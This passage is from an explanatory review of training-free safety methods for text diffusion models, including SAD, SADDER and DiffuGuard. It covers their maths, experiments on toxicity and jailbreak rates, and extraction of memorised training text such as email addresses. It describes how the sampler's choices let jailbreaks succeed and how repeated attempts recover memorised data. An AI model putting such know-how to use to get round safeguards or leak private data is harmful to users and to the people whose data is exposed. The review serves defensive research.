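Leaving out the first quarter of the steps made almost no difference, but continuing into the third quarter helped. The differences are small and the paper gives no error bars, but the pattern holds for most of the higher values of η. A high η partly offsets the decline in β̂, which may be why later steps mattered here.

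The SADDER experiments also depart from the first-quarter rule. For each of four combinations of model and prompt collection, Yusuf and colleagues chose the window for full SAD that gave the lowest unsafe rate during development. This was the first 8 of 32 steps for LLaDA on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text prefixes scored for toxicity, and the first 16 steps for the other three combinations. For the uniform-state models, Duo and UDLM, the researchers applied the correction at every step, since it can change a word at any step in these models.

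### The guidance strength

A larger η does not always make the output safer. In the SAD paper's LLaDA sweeps, small and moderate values lowered the unsafe rate, but at larger values the gains levelled off and in some configurations reversed. Yusuf and colleagues attribute the reversal to disruption of the denoising process. This could happen because, by the arithmetic above, a large b favours whatever words the references lack.

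The best values of η in that paper lie between 0.25 and 10. The main toxicity test uses 1 for MDLM and 10 for LLaDA, and the main jailbreak tests use 2 or 4. Since η stands in for the part of the exact weight that SAD leaves out, users have to tune it again for each model and reference set. Some headline results report each defence at the setting that gave the lowest attack success rate. Choosing the setting after seeing the results makes a method look somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

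The values of η selected in the SADDER paper are far higher. Full SAD uses 3,000 for LLaDA and 10,000 for Dream, and the uniform-state models use 30,000 to 150,000. The paper does not explain the increase. It gives the subtraction formula instead of the ratio formula, and it defines β as a plain average of whole-sequence probabilities, whereas the first paper averages each reference's score over its tokens. If the experiments followed those formulas, the two papers' values are on different scales. If they used the first paper's version, b would start at around 3,000 for LLaDA, hundreds of times the strength that worked best there. Either way, a user cannot carry a value of η from one paper to the other. For LLaDA, 3,000 was also the highest value tested, so the best setting may be higher.

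The uniform-state experiments show how the results change with η. Yusuf and colleagues ran full SAD on 300 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating outputs in 128 steps. The figures are averages over five runs, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. BERTScore (out of 100) is measured on 300 separate harmless prompts.

| η | Duo: unsafe rate | Duo: BERTScore | UDLM: unsafe rate | UDLM: BERTScore |
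|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 51.3% | 81.77 | 68.5% | 80.81 |
| 30,000 | 43.4% | 81.77 | 57.1% | 80.50 |
| 50,000 | 42.0% | 81.50 | 52.9% | 80.40 |
| 100,000 | 42.8% | 81.04 | 47.4% | 80.49 |
| 150,000 | 41.1% | 80.76 | 49.5% | 80.53 |

On Duo, the lowest guidance strength already gives most of the safety gain. Raising η fivefold lowers the unsafe rate by another 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs, while BERTScore falls steadily. UDLM benefits from stronger guidance up to 100,000. Its unsafe rate is slightly higher at 150,000, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so this table alone is not enough to conclude that the trend reverses.

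### The cost in speed

Yusuf and colleagues measured LLaDA's throughput on an H100 chip. Without guidance, the model produced 0.382 texts per second. With guidance active at 64 of the 256 steps, it produced 0.313, so each text took 22% longer. With 192 active steps, it produced 0.241, so each text took 59% longer than without guidance.

Increasing the number of references from 100 to 5,000 changed the throughput by at most 2.3%, and Yusuf and colleagues conclude that the forward pass through the model dominates the running time. That is true of the run as a whole, but the figures imply that an active step takes about 80% to 90% longer than an ordinary one. Since the number of references barely affects this extra time, most of it must come from work that SAD does at every active step regardless. A likely source is the handling of some 32 million probabilities for each 256-token text.

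The correction needs no extra forward pass, so the number of generator evaluations is the same with and without SAD and does not reflect this overhead. The overhead is still small compared with that of methods that generate several complete candidates. Shortening the window is the most effective way to reduce it.

### What remains of the guarantee

The abstract of the SAD paper describes the method as steering text toward "provably safe regions of the text space". Kim and colleagues had likewise written that their safe denoiser for images "ensures" that the final samples stay away from the unwanted area. SAD's wording comes from the exact identity, but that identity needs exact inputs, which SAD does not have.

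In the same paper, Yusuf and colleagues state that practical SAD is "not a safety certificate" and list its approximations: a learned denoiser, a finite reference set, a relaxed comparison score under which a mismatched word does not rule a reference out, a weight that ignores the safe data, and a limited window. They do not bound how far the result can be from the exact safe prediction, and they interpret the reversal at high η as a sign that the gap is not always small. Their list omits the ratio formula, which gives an incorrect answer even with perfect inputs. In the SADDER paper, they write more bluntly that the SAD implementation "offers no theoretical safety guarantees on generated data", because it approximates the weight.

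Even with perfect inputs and the original subtraction, the word "provably" would still not be justified for a sampler that fills several positions at once. The identity gives the right probabilities for each position separately. When the sampler draws words independently, two words that are each common in safe texts can still form a harmful phrase, just as "living" and "kitchen" were paired in the earlier example.

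## Choosing the reference texts: toxic writing and memorised passages

SAD defines "unsafe" only through its reference set, so changing the definition takes only a new list of texts. To build the set, Yusuf and colleagues draw texts at random from a collection already labelled for safety. *Safe Denoiser for Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026), the page for their code, describes the result as a fixed table of tokens that the user builds once per tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. LLaDA and MDLM split text differently, so each needs its own table.

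### What goes into the set

For toxic writing, Yusuf and colleagues tried three sources: RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), ToxiGen and BeaverTails. ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about groups of people, labelled toxic or not. BeaverTails contains instructions with answers that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and SAD uses only the unsafe answers.

SAD scores all these texts without a prompt. The exact identity requires unsafe texts that could follow the user's particular prompt, so each prompt would need a new set. Dropping the prompt avoids this but loses information. "Add the second bottle and close the lid" could come from a recipe for salad dressing or from instructions for making a toxic gas. If the sentence is in the reference set, SAD pushes away from it in both cases. The mixture also records only how common each token is at each position, not which words occurred together.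 Yusuf and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

For the jailbreak tests, they filled the set with 1,000 answers that a LLaMA model had written to HarmBench's requests, and left out the requests themselves. They reasoned that full answers contain more of the vocabulary and style that SAD has to avoid. This choice suits SAD, which compares texts token by token at the same positions. A request such as "Explain how to pick a lock" shares almost no words with an answer that begins "Step 1: Insert the tension wrench". However, they did not test SAD with the requests alone, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

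In the SADDER experiments, Yusuf and colleagues collected harmful answers from LLaDA-Instruct itself. They gave it 3,900 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and removed safe answers, refusals and duplicates, which left 357 answers, about 9%. For toxic continuations, they used up to 2,000 responses from the same dataset as the test prompts and excluded any whose prompt also appeared in the test. The first paper describes no such exclusion and lists "held-out reference construction" as future work. Overlap matters most for its jailbreak results, where HarmBench supplied both references and test prompts.

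### Results on toxic prompts

In the main toxicity test, Yusuf and colleagues had MDLM and LLaDA-Base continue RTP prompts with a toxicity score of at least 0.8 out of 1. They chose RTP partly because it comes from the same web collection as MDLM's training data. They used 1,000 reference texts for MDLM and 500 for LLaDA. They judged the outputs with Llama Guard 3 and calculated the BERTScores on harmless prompts.

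| Source of references | MDLM: unsafe rate | MDLM: BERTScore | LLaDA-Base: unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 38.4% | 0.554 | 19.8% |
| RTP | 32.6% | 0.555 | 14.8% |
| ToxiGen | 32.8% | 0.531 | 17.6% |
| BeaverTails | 33.4% | 0.553 | 16.0% |

At best, SAD prevented about one unsafe output in seven for MDLM and one in four for LLaDA. Yusuf and colleagues do not state the number of prompts, but every rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which fits 500. With 500 prompts, the best results would be 163 unsafe texts instead of 192 for MDLM and 74 instead of 99 for LLaDA. If the guided and unguided runs were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points for MDLM and 5 points for LLaDA, roughly as large as the reductions. Using the same prompts in both runs probably narrows the margin, but calculating the narrower margin would require the results for each prompt.

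The better evidence that the effect is real is that unsafe rates also fell in a second experiment on a separate subset of prompts (described below) and in later tests for the SADDER paper, where full SAD lowered Dream-Base's unsafe rate on BeaverTails prompts from 38.7% to 22.7%.

The table gives weaker evidence about which source is best. For MDLM, the three sources differ by at most 0.8 points, or four texts in 500. For LLaDA, RTP beats ToxiGen by 2.8 points, or 14 texts, which could also be chance. Yusuf and colleagues think RTP did best because the references and the prompts came from the same dataset. This is plausible, and one could test it by drawing the prompts from BeaverTails and checking whether BeaverTails references then do best. They also write that the choice of references matters more than any other design decision, but these differences are too small to support that claim.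 Elsewhere in the paper, they say the guidance window has the largest effect on the balance between safety and quality.

The paper describes BERTScore as essentially unchanged, which is accurate for RTP and BeaverTails, but the score fell by 0.023 with ToxiGen. The test includes no BERTScore for LLaDA, so the evidence that steering preserves quality covers only the smaller model.

Yusuf and colleagues also break the results down by Llama Guard's 14 hazard categories. These are the categories with the highest unguided rates:

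| Hazard | MDLM | MDLM with SAD | LLaDA-Base | LLaDA-Base with SAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | 8.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 2.8% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Hate | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Violent crimes | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

These figures come from several runs, because Yusuf and colleagues report the configuration with the lowest rate for each category, both with and without SAD. This is probably why MDLM's unguided rates add up to only 16.8% across all 14 categories, although 38.4% of its outputs were unsafe in the main test. Reporting the lowest rate also favours SAD if, as seems likely, SAD was run in more configurations. Suppose one text in 500 falls into a category on average. About 37% of runs will then contain no such text, and the best of five runs will show a rate of zero 90% of the time, even if SAD does nothing. The fall in defamation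 is too large to explain this way, but the many drops from 0.2% to zero are very weak evidence that SAD works.

### How many references are enough

The second experiment varied the size of the reference set from 100 to 5,000 texts. It used weaker guidance than the main test, and its baselines were slightly different because it used separate prompts and a separate random seed.

| Number of references | MDLM: unsafe rate | LLaDA-Base: unsafe rate |
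|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 37.8% | 20.8% |
| 100 | 34.8% | 18.6% |
| 500 | 33.0% | 14.6% |
| 1,000 | 31.2% | 14.6% |
| 5,000 | 32.8% | 16.2% |

Yusuf and colleagues recommend 500 to 1,000 references. They attribute the weaker results at 5,000 to extra references taking weight away from the relevant ones once the set covers the main kinds of unsafe text. They add that a reference gets almost no weight when its tokens conflict with the half-finished text.

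These two statements conflict, because irrelevant references that get almost no weight cannot take much from the others. They would get almost none if SAD weighted each reference by the exact probability that noising it produces the half-finished text. The formula used in the experiments spreads the weights much more evenly, because it uses each reference's average score per token. With the SAD paper's settings for LLaDA, one extra matching token multiplies the weight of a 20-token reference by about 1.8, and that of a 200-token reference by only 1.06.

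With even weights, each text counts for less in a larger set, about 1% of the mixture with 100 references and 0.02% with 5,000. But the added texts come from the same collection, so the proportion of relevant ones should stay the same. If 5% of the references resemble the current text, together they have roughly 5% of the weight in a set of either size. A larger random sample only makes the mixture more stable, so the results should level off without getting worse. Dilution would become a problem if a user added a different kind of text, such as examples of fraud to a set of insults.

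The decline may also be due to chance. Both models did 1.6 points worse with 5,000 references than with 1,000, a difference of eight texts in 500, but the margin of error for this comparison is about 4 to 6 points. In discussing limitations, Yusuf and colleagues suggest another cause for the plateau: large sets contain many near-duplicates, which add little. They did not remove duplicates or check how much of the hazard list each set covered. In practice, the data suggest that a few hundred references work about as well as several thousand.

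### Memorised passages

Deciding which texts are toxic takes judgement, but a developer who wants to stop a model from reciting particular training passages knows exactly which texts to avoid. Those passages form the unsafe set, and the rest of the training data is the safe set. This application of SAD comes closest to the clean partition in the exact identity.

To test it, Yusuf and colleagues used the same fine-tuned MDLM as in the guidance-window comparison above. They had trained it for 630 epochs (full passes) on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words. This gave it far more opportunity to memorise than a typical model trained on the web. They gave it the first 90% of a training passage and let it write the rest.

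Their measure, fuzzy overlap, takes runs of ten consecutive tokens from one text, finds the most similar run in the other, and averages the share of matching characters. It catches near-copies that differ by a word or two. At best, SAD lowered the overlap from 18.59% to 15.94%, with 500 references and η = 128. The overlap was already between 17.2% and 17.5% at η = 2, so making the guidance 64 times stronger lowered it by at most about another 1.5 points. Unrelated English texts also share some characters by chance, so the score would not reach zero even without memorisation. Yusuf and colleagues do not report this floor, which makes it hard to judge how much of the memorised overlap SAD removed.

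BERTScore stayed between about 0.51 and 0.52 at every setting, which the researchers take as a sign that quality did not drop. But they computed it on the same 500 training passages, comparing the output with the ending that the model was supposed not to copy. The stable score therefore shows that the output stayed equally close in meaning to that ending. A faithful paraphrase might be acceptable for a copyrighted article, but it would still leak the contents of a private medical record.

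More basically, the evaluated passages may not have been in the reference set at all. Yusuf and colleagues never state that they were. They drew the references at random from the training data, and also drew "500 distinct sequences" at random for evaluation, where "distinct" could mean that these sequences were not among the references. WikiText-103 yields roughly 100,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, so independent draws of 1,000 and 500 passages would have only about five in common.

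If most of the passages were outside the reference set, the experiment did not test whether the method protects listed texts. Under the paper's definition, those passages were safe data, so a perfect correction would not have changed the model's ability to recite them. The lower overlap would then be a side effect, perhaps because the guidance disturbed the model's wording in general. If the passages were in the set, a drop of 2.65 points is small for a method that has the exact text to avoid.

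### Extraction by repeated attempts

Fuzzy overlap does not measure what a persistent attacker could recover by trying many times. For this, Yusuf and colleagues turned to a measure from Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*. It hides some of the tokens in a training passage and asks the model to restore them. The passage counts as extractable if the model restores every hidden token exactly, at least once in n attempts, with probability at least p. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p_z, the condition is

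1 − (1 − p_z)^n ≥ p

Both groups of researchers set n to 10,000. For p = 50%, only about one attempt in 14,400 then needs to succeed, and for p = 99%, about one in 2,200. A patient attacker could therefore obtain an "extractable" passage, though the model may almost never produce it in ordinary use.

Luo and colleagues calculate p_z from the model's probabilities. At each denoising step, they take the probability of every true token the model has to fill in, given the true tokens already in place. They multiply these probabilities over all steps and average the result over many random runs. The calculation agreed closely with 100,000 actual generations for each of 200 passages.

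They also proved that, for a fixed order of filling in, using more steps cannot lower the chance of exact recovery if more correct context never makes a prediction worse. With more steps, each token has more correct neighbours to guide it. The effect was large for LLaDA after one epoch of fine-tuning on the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence. Given the 100 tokens before each of 3,000 email addresses, an attacker could extract 9 addresses when LLaDA filled all the blanks in one step and 179 when it filled them one by one (n = 10,000, p = 50%). For phone numbers, the counts were 7 and 23. Luo and colleagues also trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data. The diffusion model leaked 16 addresses even when it filled in one token at a time, while the autoregressive model leaked 213.

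Yusuf and colleagues applied the measure to their fine-tuned MDLM. They hid either random tokens or the last tokens of each passage:

| Hidden tokens | Extractable at p = 50% | With SAD | Extractable at p = 99% | With SAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 11.0% | 37.8% | 7.0% |
| Random 5% | 99.8% | 81.5% | 99.8% | 76.0% |
| Random 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Last 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
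| Last 5% | 2.2% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Last 3% | 20.4% | 1.0% | 13.8% | 0.5% |

When 3% of the tokens were hidden at random, every passage remained extractable. When the last 10% were hidden, no passage was extractable even without SAD, so SAD could not improve the result.

The result with 3% of tokens hidden probably has little to do with memorisation. In a 100-token passage, the length that Luo and colleagues used, only three tokens are hidden. The model meets the 50% standard if it gives each true token a probability of about 4%, which should often be possible even for text that was not in its training data, because the other 97% of the passage is visible. With ten hidden tokens, the required probability rises to about 38% per token, which is harder to reach, but many missing words are easy to guess from the text on both sides.

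In their own tests, Luo and colleagues randomly masked 20% to 30% of the tokens. To separate memorising from guessing, they compared Enron emails from the training data with unseen emails from a spam collection. Their models consistently gave the masked tokens a higher probability in the training emails. The SAD experiment has no comparison with unseen text, so it is unclear how many of the 62.2% were memorised and how many were merely predictable.

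Multiplying probabilities also makes the measure very sensitive to changes in each token's probability. If SAD lowers the typical probability of ten true tokens from 50% to 35%, the chance of restoring all ten falls from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 36,000, and the passage no longer counts as extractable. With three hidden tokens, the same change lowers the chance from 12.5% to 4.3%, and the passage still easily counts as extractable. This could explain why SAD reduced extraction by 82% in the best-known condition, reduced fuzzy overlap by only 14%, and made no difference when 3% of the tokens were hidden at random.

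The unguided model was tested on 500 passages and SAD on 200. If both samples were random, the margin of error on the drop from 62.2% to 11.0% is about 6 points, so chance cannot explain it. Yusuf and colleagues do not say whether the 200 passages were among the 500. They also do not report the guidance strength, the window or the reference set for this test, and again do not say whether the evaluated passages were references.

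Whether a passage is in the reference set could matter far more here than in the overlap test. Suppose 90 of a passage's 100 tokens are visible and SAD includes them in its scoring. An identical reference would then have more than 10,000 times the weight of a reference with no matches, and SAD would steer specifically away from that passage. Running the test on passages in the reference set, other training passages and unseen Wikipedia articles could show whether this happens. Targeted protection would reduce recovery mainly for passages in the set, whereas a general loss of accuracy would reduce it for all three groups.

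## Correcting only the positions that look risky

When a half-finished text resembles the references, SAD corrects every masked position with the same strength, even those that will hold "the" or "and". In SADDER, Yusuf and colleagues test each position and apply SAD's correction only where the model's activations look unsafe.

### Which side of the midpoint

At each layer, a language model represents every position in the text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Texts with similar content tend to have similar activations, so the average activation over harmful answers should differ from the average over safe ones. The idea of using this difference comes from CSD (contrastive safety direction), an earlier safety method that edits the activations themselves.

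SADDER needs some preparation before it generates anything:

1. Collect prompts with harmful responses and prompts with safe ones.
2. Run each prompt and response through the model and average the activations at one chosen layer over the tokens of the response.
3. Average these results over all the harmful responses to get a point H, and over all the safe responses to get a point S.
4. Compute the midpoint m = (H + S) / 2 and the direction v = (H − S) / ‖H − S‖, an arrow of length 1 that points from the safe average to the harmful one.

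During generation, SADDER scores the activation h_l of each masked position l:

s_l = ⟨h_l − m, v⟩

The angle brackets mean that matching entries of the two lists are multiplied and the products added up. The gate a_l is 1 if the score is positive and 0 otherwise. A positive score means that the activation lies closer to H than to S. The corrected prediction at position l is then

E_data + η · β · a_l · (E_data − E_unsafe)

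which is SAD's correction where the gate is open and the model's own prediction where it is closed.

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Let H = (4, 2) and S = (0, −1). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so v = (0.8, 0.6), and the midpoint is (2, 0.5). Three masked positions might then score as follows:

| Activation | Score | Distance to H | Distance to S | SAD's correction |
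|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.6 | applied |
| (1, 1) | −0.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 | none |
| (0, 3) | −0.1 | 4.1 | 4.0 | none |

Without the midpoint subtraction, the scores would be 3.0, 1.4 and 1.8, and a threshold of zero would select all three positions. CSD does not subtract the midpoint, so it needs a threshold set by hand.

The scoring adds very little computation, because the pass that produces the token probabilities also produces the activations. If no gate is open, SADDER skips the comparison with the references at that step. The gate determines only where SADDER applies a correction. The unsafe weight β still describes the text as a whole, so a position that barely crosses the midpoint gets the same correction strength as one far beyond it.

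The direction captures whatever distinguishes the two sets of responses, which may not be harmfulness alone. For the jailbreak tests, Yusuf and colleagues used refusals as the safe responses, so the direction probably also measures whether the model is complying with a request. If so, a helpful answer to a harmless question could land on the harmful side. In addition, H and S come from finished texts, while in a masked model the gate scores positions that are still blank. Blank positions may have systematically different activations, and Yusuf and colleagues do not check whether the midpoint works for them.

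### Warm-up and remasking

Yusuf and colleagues also tested two optional additions. One is a warm-up, in which full SAD corrects every masked position during the first eight of 32 steps and the gate takes over for the next eight. This protects the text before the model has written much for the gate to judge. Other research also suggests that the early steps matter. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) traced how LLaDA and Dream respond to harmful prompts. They found that signs of refusal are concentrated in the early steps and that the tokens kept early can strongly shape whether the answer is safe.

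The other addition is remasking, which turns tokens the model has already written back into blanks so that it can fill them again. One version remasks the written token with the highest score at each step, even if that score is negative. The other remasks every written token with a positive score. The model then processes the changed text, and the gate again selects which blanks to correct. A remasked position may therefore get no correction, and the model can write the same token again.

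Each step with remasking needs an extra pass through the model. Reopening one token per step over a 16-step window raised the number of passes from 32 to 47. Adding remasking to the gate had an inconsistent effect on the unsafe rate, ranging from a 2.4-point fall to a 5.0-point rise across LLaDA-Base and Dream-Base and two prompt collections, with settings tuned separately for each version.

### When the gated correction would be exact

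SAD's identity assumes one correction for the whole text, so a gate that switches it on and off by position breaks the identity. Yusuf and colleagues prove a replacement for single positions. They imagine an oracle that reads any finished text and rates how unsafe it is at position l, from 0 to 1. Let π_l be the average rating over all the finished texts that could lie behind the current draft, weighted by their probabilities. The gated correction is exact at position l if

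η · β · a_l = π_l / (1 − π_l)

so the strength has to equal the odds that the position is unsafe. The proof repeats the algebra of the original identity for each position.

Suppose a draft reads "□ the □" and has three possible completions, "pet the dog" (40%), "kick the ball" (40%) and "kick the dog" (20%), and the oracle flags only the word "dog" in "kick the dog". For the second blank, π is 0.2 and the exact strength is 0.25. The correction lowers "dog" from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.25 × (0.6 − 1) = 0.5, which is its probability once "kick the dog" is excluded. For the first blank, π is 0, so the gate should stay closed and "kick" stays at 0.6.

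Each position is now correct by its own standard, but the two results do not describe the same set of safe texts. Without "kick the dog", the remaining completions are equally likely, and "kick" should have a probability of 0.5. A second theorem states when this conflict disappears. It defines a global target by weighting every finished text by its safety at all positions multiplied together. The correction at position l agrees with that target if and only if

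Cov(R_l, x_l) = 0

where x_l is the token at position l and R_l is the combined safety of all the other positions. The covariance is calculated over the texts that count as safe at position l. In plain terms, knowing the word at this position must not help to predict whether the rest of the text is safe. In the example it does help, because "pet" is always followed by something safe and "kick" is not. The covariance between "kick" and the safety of the rest is −0.08.

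If the oracle had marked both words of "kick the dog" as unsafe, both blanks would have needed a strength of 0.25, and "kick" would have dropped to 0.5 as required. Ordinary SAD works this way because it treats a whole text as either safe or unsafe. The conflict arises only when the correction targets individual positions. Words in a sentence depend on one another, so the covariance will rarely be exactly zero. The theorem covers only this one global target, and Yusuf and colleagues note that it does not guarantee that any shared target exists.

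Neither condition can be checked in practice, because nobody has the oracle. Someone could complete a draft many times and label the results with a classifier, but classifiers such as Llama Guard label whole texts, not single positions. Yusuf and colleagues describe the activation score as a surrogate for π_l "without formal guarantees".

The design also makes the first condition almost impossible to satisfy. A closed gate is exact only if the position has no chance of being unsafe. All open positions get the same strength, which is exact only if they are all equally likely to be unsafe. The proof also requires the unsafe average at each position to give more weight to references that are unsafe at that position, but SADDER uses the same reference weights everywhere. The theorems therefore describe an ideal gate, and only experiments can show how well the actual one works.

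### The gate against random selection

A gate could lower the unsafe rate just by letting through some of SAD's correction, whichever positions it picks. To test this, Yusuf and colleagues replaced the gate with a random choice of the same number of positions and kept the same layer, guidance strength and window. They used 600 prompts each from RTP and BeaverTails, with three runs per prompt, and had the models write 32 tokens in 32 steps.

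The table shows the unsafe rate with the gate minus the rate with random selection, in percentage points, so a negative number means the unsafe rate was lower with the gate. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Version of SADDER | LLaDA-Base, RTP | LLaDA-Base, BeaverTails | Dream-Base, RTP | Dream-Base, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate only | −3.3 (−5.4 to −1.3) | −0.7 (−3.9 to 2.4) | −2.7 (−5.5 to 0.1) | +3.4 (0.8 to 5.9) |
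| One token remasked per step | not tested | not tested | −2.6 (−5.3 to 0.3) | +5.3 (2.7 to 7.9) |
| All positive-score tokens remasked | not tested | not tested | +0.6 (−1.7 to 2.7) | +2.6 (0.1 to 5.1) |
| Warm-up | not tested | not tested | +0.4 (−1.4 to 2.3) | +0.1 (−1.7 to 1.8) |

The gate clearly beat random selection in one of the ten comparisons and clearly lost in three. The differences in the other six could be due to chance. With the warm-up, the differences are close to zero partly because both runs apply full SAD for the first eight steps.

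Without guidance, 38.7% of Dream's outputs on BeaverTails were unsafe. Correcting only the positions the gate selected lowered this to 34.1%, while correcting the same number of randomly chosen positions lowered it to about 30.7%. Correcting every masked position lowered it to 22.7%, so most of the available safety gain came from positions the gate had skipped.

The paper does not explain why random selection did better there. It may be because the random choice changes from step to step, so a position that stays blank for several steps will probably be corrected at least once. The gate tends to select the same positions, so one with a persistently low score may never be corrected before the model fills it in. Dream's activations at blank positions may also contain little information about which words will be harmful.

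A second set of controls tests the score on words that the model has already written. Here Yusuf and colleagues remasked the same number of tokens at random instead of choosing them by score:

| Version of SADDER | LLaDA-Base, RTP | LLaDA-Base, BeaverTails | Dream-Base, RTP | Dream-Base, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token remasked per step | −3.4 (−6.3 to −0.6) | −6.1 (−9.1 to −3.1) | −2.8 (−5.7 to 0.2) | −1.6 (−4.5 to 1.2) |
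| All positive-score tokens remasked | −1.7 (−3.5 to 0.1) | +1.9 (−0.6 to 4.6) | −2.2 (−4.5 to 0.2) | +0.2 (−2.1 to 2.5) |
| Warm-up and all positive-score tokens remasked | −4.8 (−6.9 to −2.8) | −1.8 (−4.5 to 0.8) | not tested | not tested |

Choosing positions by score was clearly better in three of these ten comparisons and clearly worse in none. The score therefore seems more useful for finding harmful words already in the text than for predicting where they will appear. Blank positions may explain this, because the averages H and S come from written words.

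Both tables cover only the unsafe rate. SADDER usually disturbs harmless text less than full SAD does, and Yusuf and colleagues present this as its main advantage. But any method that corrects fewer positions should disturb harmless text less. They did not measure the quality of harmless continuations when positions were selected at random, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the gate's selection of positions.

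### Models that can change any token

Because uniform-state models can revise any token, the correction can still act on a position after the sampler has filled it. Sahoo, Deschenaux and colleagues (2025), in *The Diffusion Duality*, the paper that introduced Duo, write the forward process for a vocabulary of K tokens as

q(x_t | x_0) = Cat(x_t ; α_t x_0 + (1 − α_t) / K)

When Yusuf and colleagues tested SADDER on Duo and UDLM, the gate therefore scored every position at every step, including those that already held plausible words.

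The formula also helps explain the very high guidance strengths in these tests. At the start of generation, every token is random and matches a given reference token with probability 1/K. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the probability of matching an entire 100-token text would be about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. If β were the plain average of such probabilities, as the SADDER paper defines it, even η = 150,000 would have no effect. The correction did have an effect, so the experiments must have used some adjustment. If the experiments averaged each reference's score over its tokens, as the first paper does, β would start near 1/50,000, and η values of 30,000 to 150,000 would give an initial strength between 0.6 and 3.

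The next table adds SADDER, reading activations at layer 12, to the unsafe rates for full SAD from the earlier comparison of guidance strengths:

| η | Duo: full SAD | Duo: SADDER | UDLM: full SAD | UDLM: SADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 51.3% | 51.3% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| 30,000 | 43.4% | 47.2% | 57.1% | 57.9% |
| 50,000 | 42.0% | 43.0% | 52.9% | 51.9% |
| 100,000 | 42.8% | 45.0% | 47.4% | 48.0% |
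| 150,000 | 41.1% | 43.6% | 49.5% | 45.9% |

On UDLM, SADDER's best result in the table is 45.9%, against 47.4% for full SAD. The 1.5-point gap is about the size of its standard error, so the two are effectively tied on safety. Layers 6 and 9 gave slightly lower rates at the highest strength, 45.1% and 44.5%. SADDER preserved harmless text better, with a BERTScore of 80.92 out of 100 at η = 150,000, against 80.81 for the unguided model and 80.49 for full SAD at its safest setting.

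On Duo, full SAD was safer than SADDER at every strength, whichever of the three layers SADDER used. SADDER again had the higher BERTScore, with the largest gap at η = 150,000 (81.68 against 80.76). At equal quality, the two methods were about level. Full SAD had 43.4% unsafe outputs at a BERTScore of 81.77, and SADDER at η = 50,000 had 43.0% at 81.86, differences well within the variation between runs. Yusuf and colleagues argue that full SAD wins at equal quality, but they compare it with a worse SADDER setting from their results, which had 45.0% unsafe outputs at a BERTScore of 81.77. Lowering the strength of full SAD preserved Duo's text about as well as adding the gate.

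Other methods did better on Duo but were less consistent. With the same number of passes, CSD left 35.1% of outputs unsafe when it used layer 9, but 48.3% at layer 6 and 50.6% at layer 12. SADDER's rate on Duo varied by at most 2.2 points between layers at a given strength, so it depends less on the choice of layer. On UDLM, CSD's best result was 53.5%. Best-of-eight reached 33.1% on Duo with eight times as many passes, but on UDLM it left 69.7% of outputs unsafe, no better than without guidance. The scoring model that picked the best candidate may have rated UDLM's text differently from Llama Guard.

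Yusuf and colleagues report no random-selection control for either uniform-state model, but they do show how often the gate opens. On unguided continuations of unsafe prompts, the share of open positions generally rose as the text took shape. They interpret this as the activations becoming more informative. The share could also rise simply because the activations of random text lie on the safe side of the midpoint and move away from that side as real words replace the noise. Plotting the same curve for harmless prompts would help separate these explanations, but the paper shows it only for unsafe ones.

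They also tried a softer gate that opens gradually as the score rises:

a_l = max( 2σ(s_l / τ) − 1, 0 )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and τ sets how gradually the gate opens. With τ = 100, a score of 100 opens the gate to 0.46, and with τ = 30 the same score opens it to 0.93. Yusuf and colleagues tested τ = 30, 70 and 100. On UDLM, the soft gates and the strict gate gave the same results at every guidance strength. On Duo, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. They therefore kept the strict gate, which has no extra setting to tune.

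Graded strengths may still be useful despite this result. UDLM's unsafe rate depends on η, so a gate that was often only half open should have changed the results. Most of the positive scores may have been so large that even the soft gates were almost fully open. The paper does not report the size of the scores, so we cannot tell from this test whether matching the strength to each position's risk, as the first theorem requires, would help.

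## Other training-free safety methods for text diffusion models

Several other methods make a text diffusion model safer without retraining it, including CSD, from which SADDER takes its unsafe direction. Some change which guesses the sampler keeps, and others shift the model's activations. One adds a fixed score to every token, and the methods that need the most computation generate several drafts and pick among them. None of them compares the draft with stored unsafe texts, so each needs another way to recognise unsafe content.

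### Choosing which guesses to keep

LLaDA's sampler keeps the guesses the model is most confident in. *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps jailbreaks succeed. Given jailbreak prompts, LLaDA-Instruct assigned high probabilities to refusal words such as "sorry" and compliant words such as "Here" at the same time, at different positions. If the model is slightly more confident in the compliant word, the sampler keeps it and the refusal may never appear. Keeping guesses at random instead lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 24.0% to 20.7%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 74.7% to 63.9%.

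DiffuGuard therefore concentrates the randomness in the early steps. At step n of N, it ranks each guess by

(1 − α_n) · c + α_n · R, with α_n = α_0 (1 − (n − 1)/(N − 1))

where c is the model's confidence and R is a random number between 0 and 1. For LLaDA, α_0 is 0.3. Suppose two guesses have confidences of 0.9 and 0.7. At the first step the weaker guess ranks higher about 14% of the time. By the halfway point it can no longer win, because the random terms are too small to close the gap.

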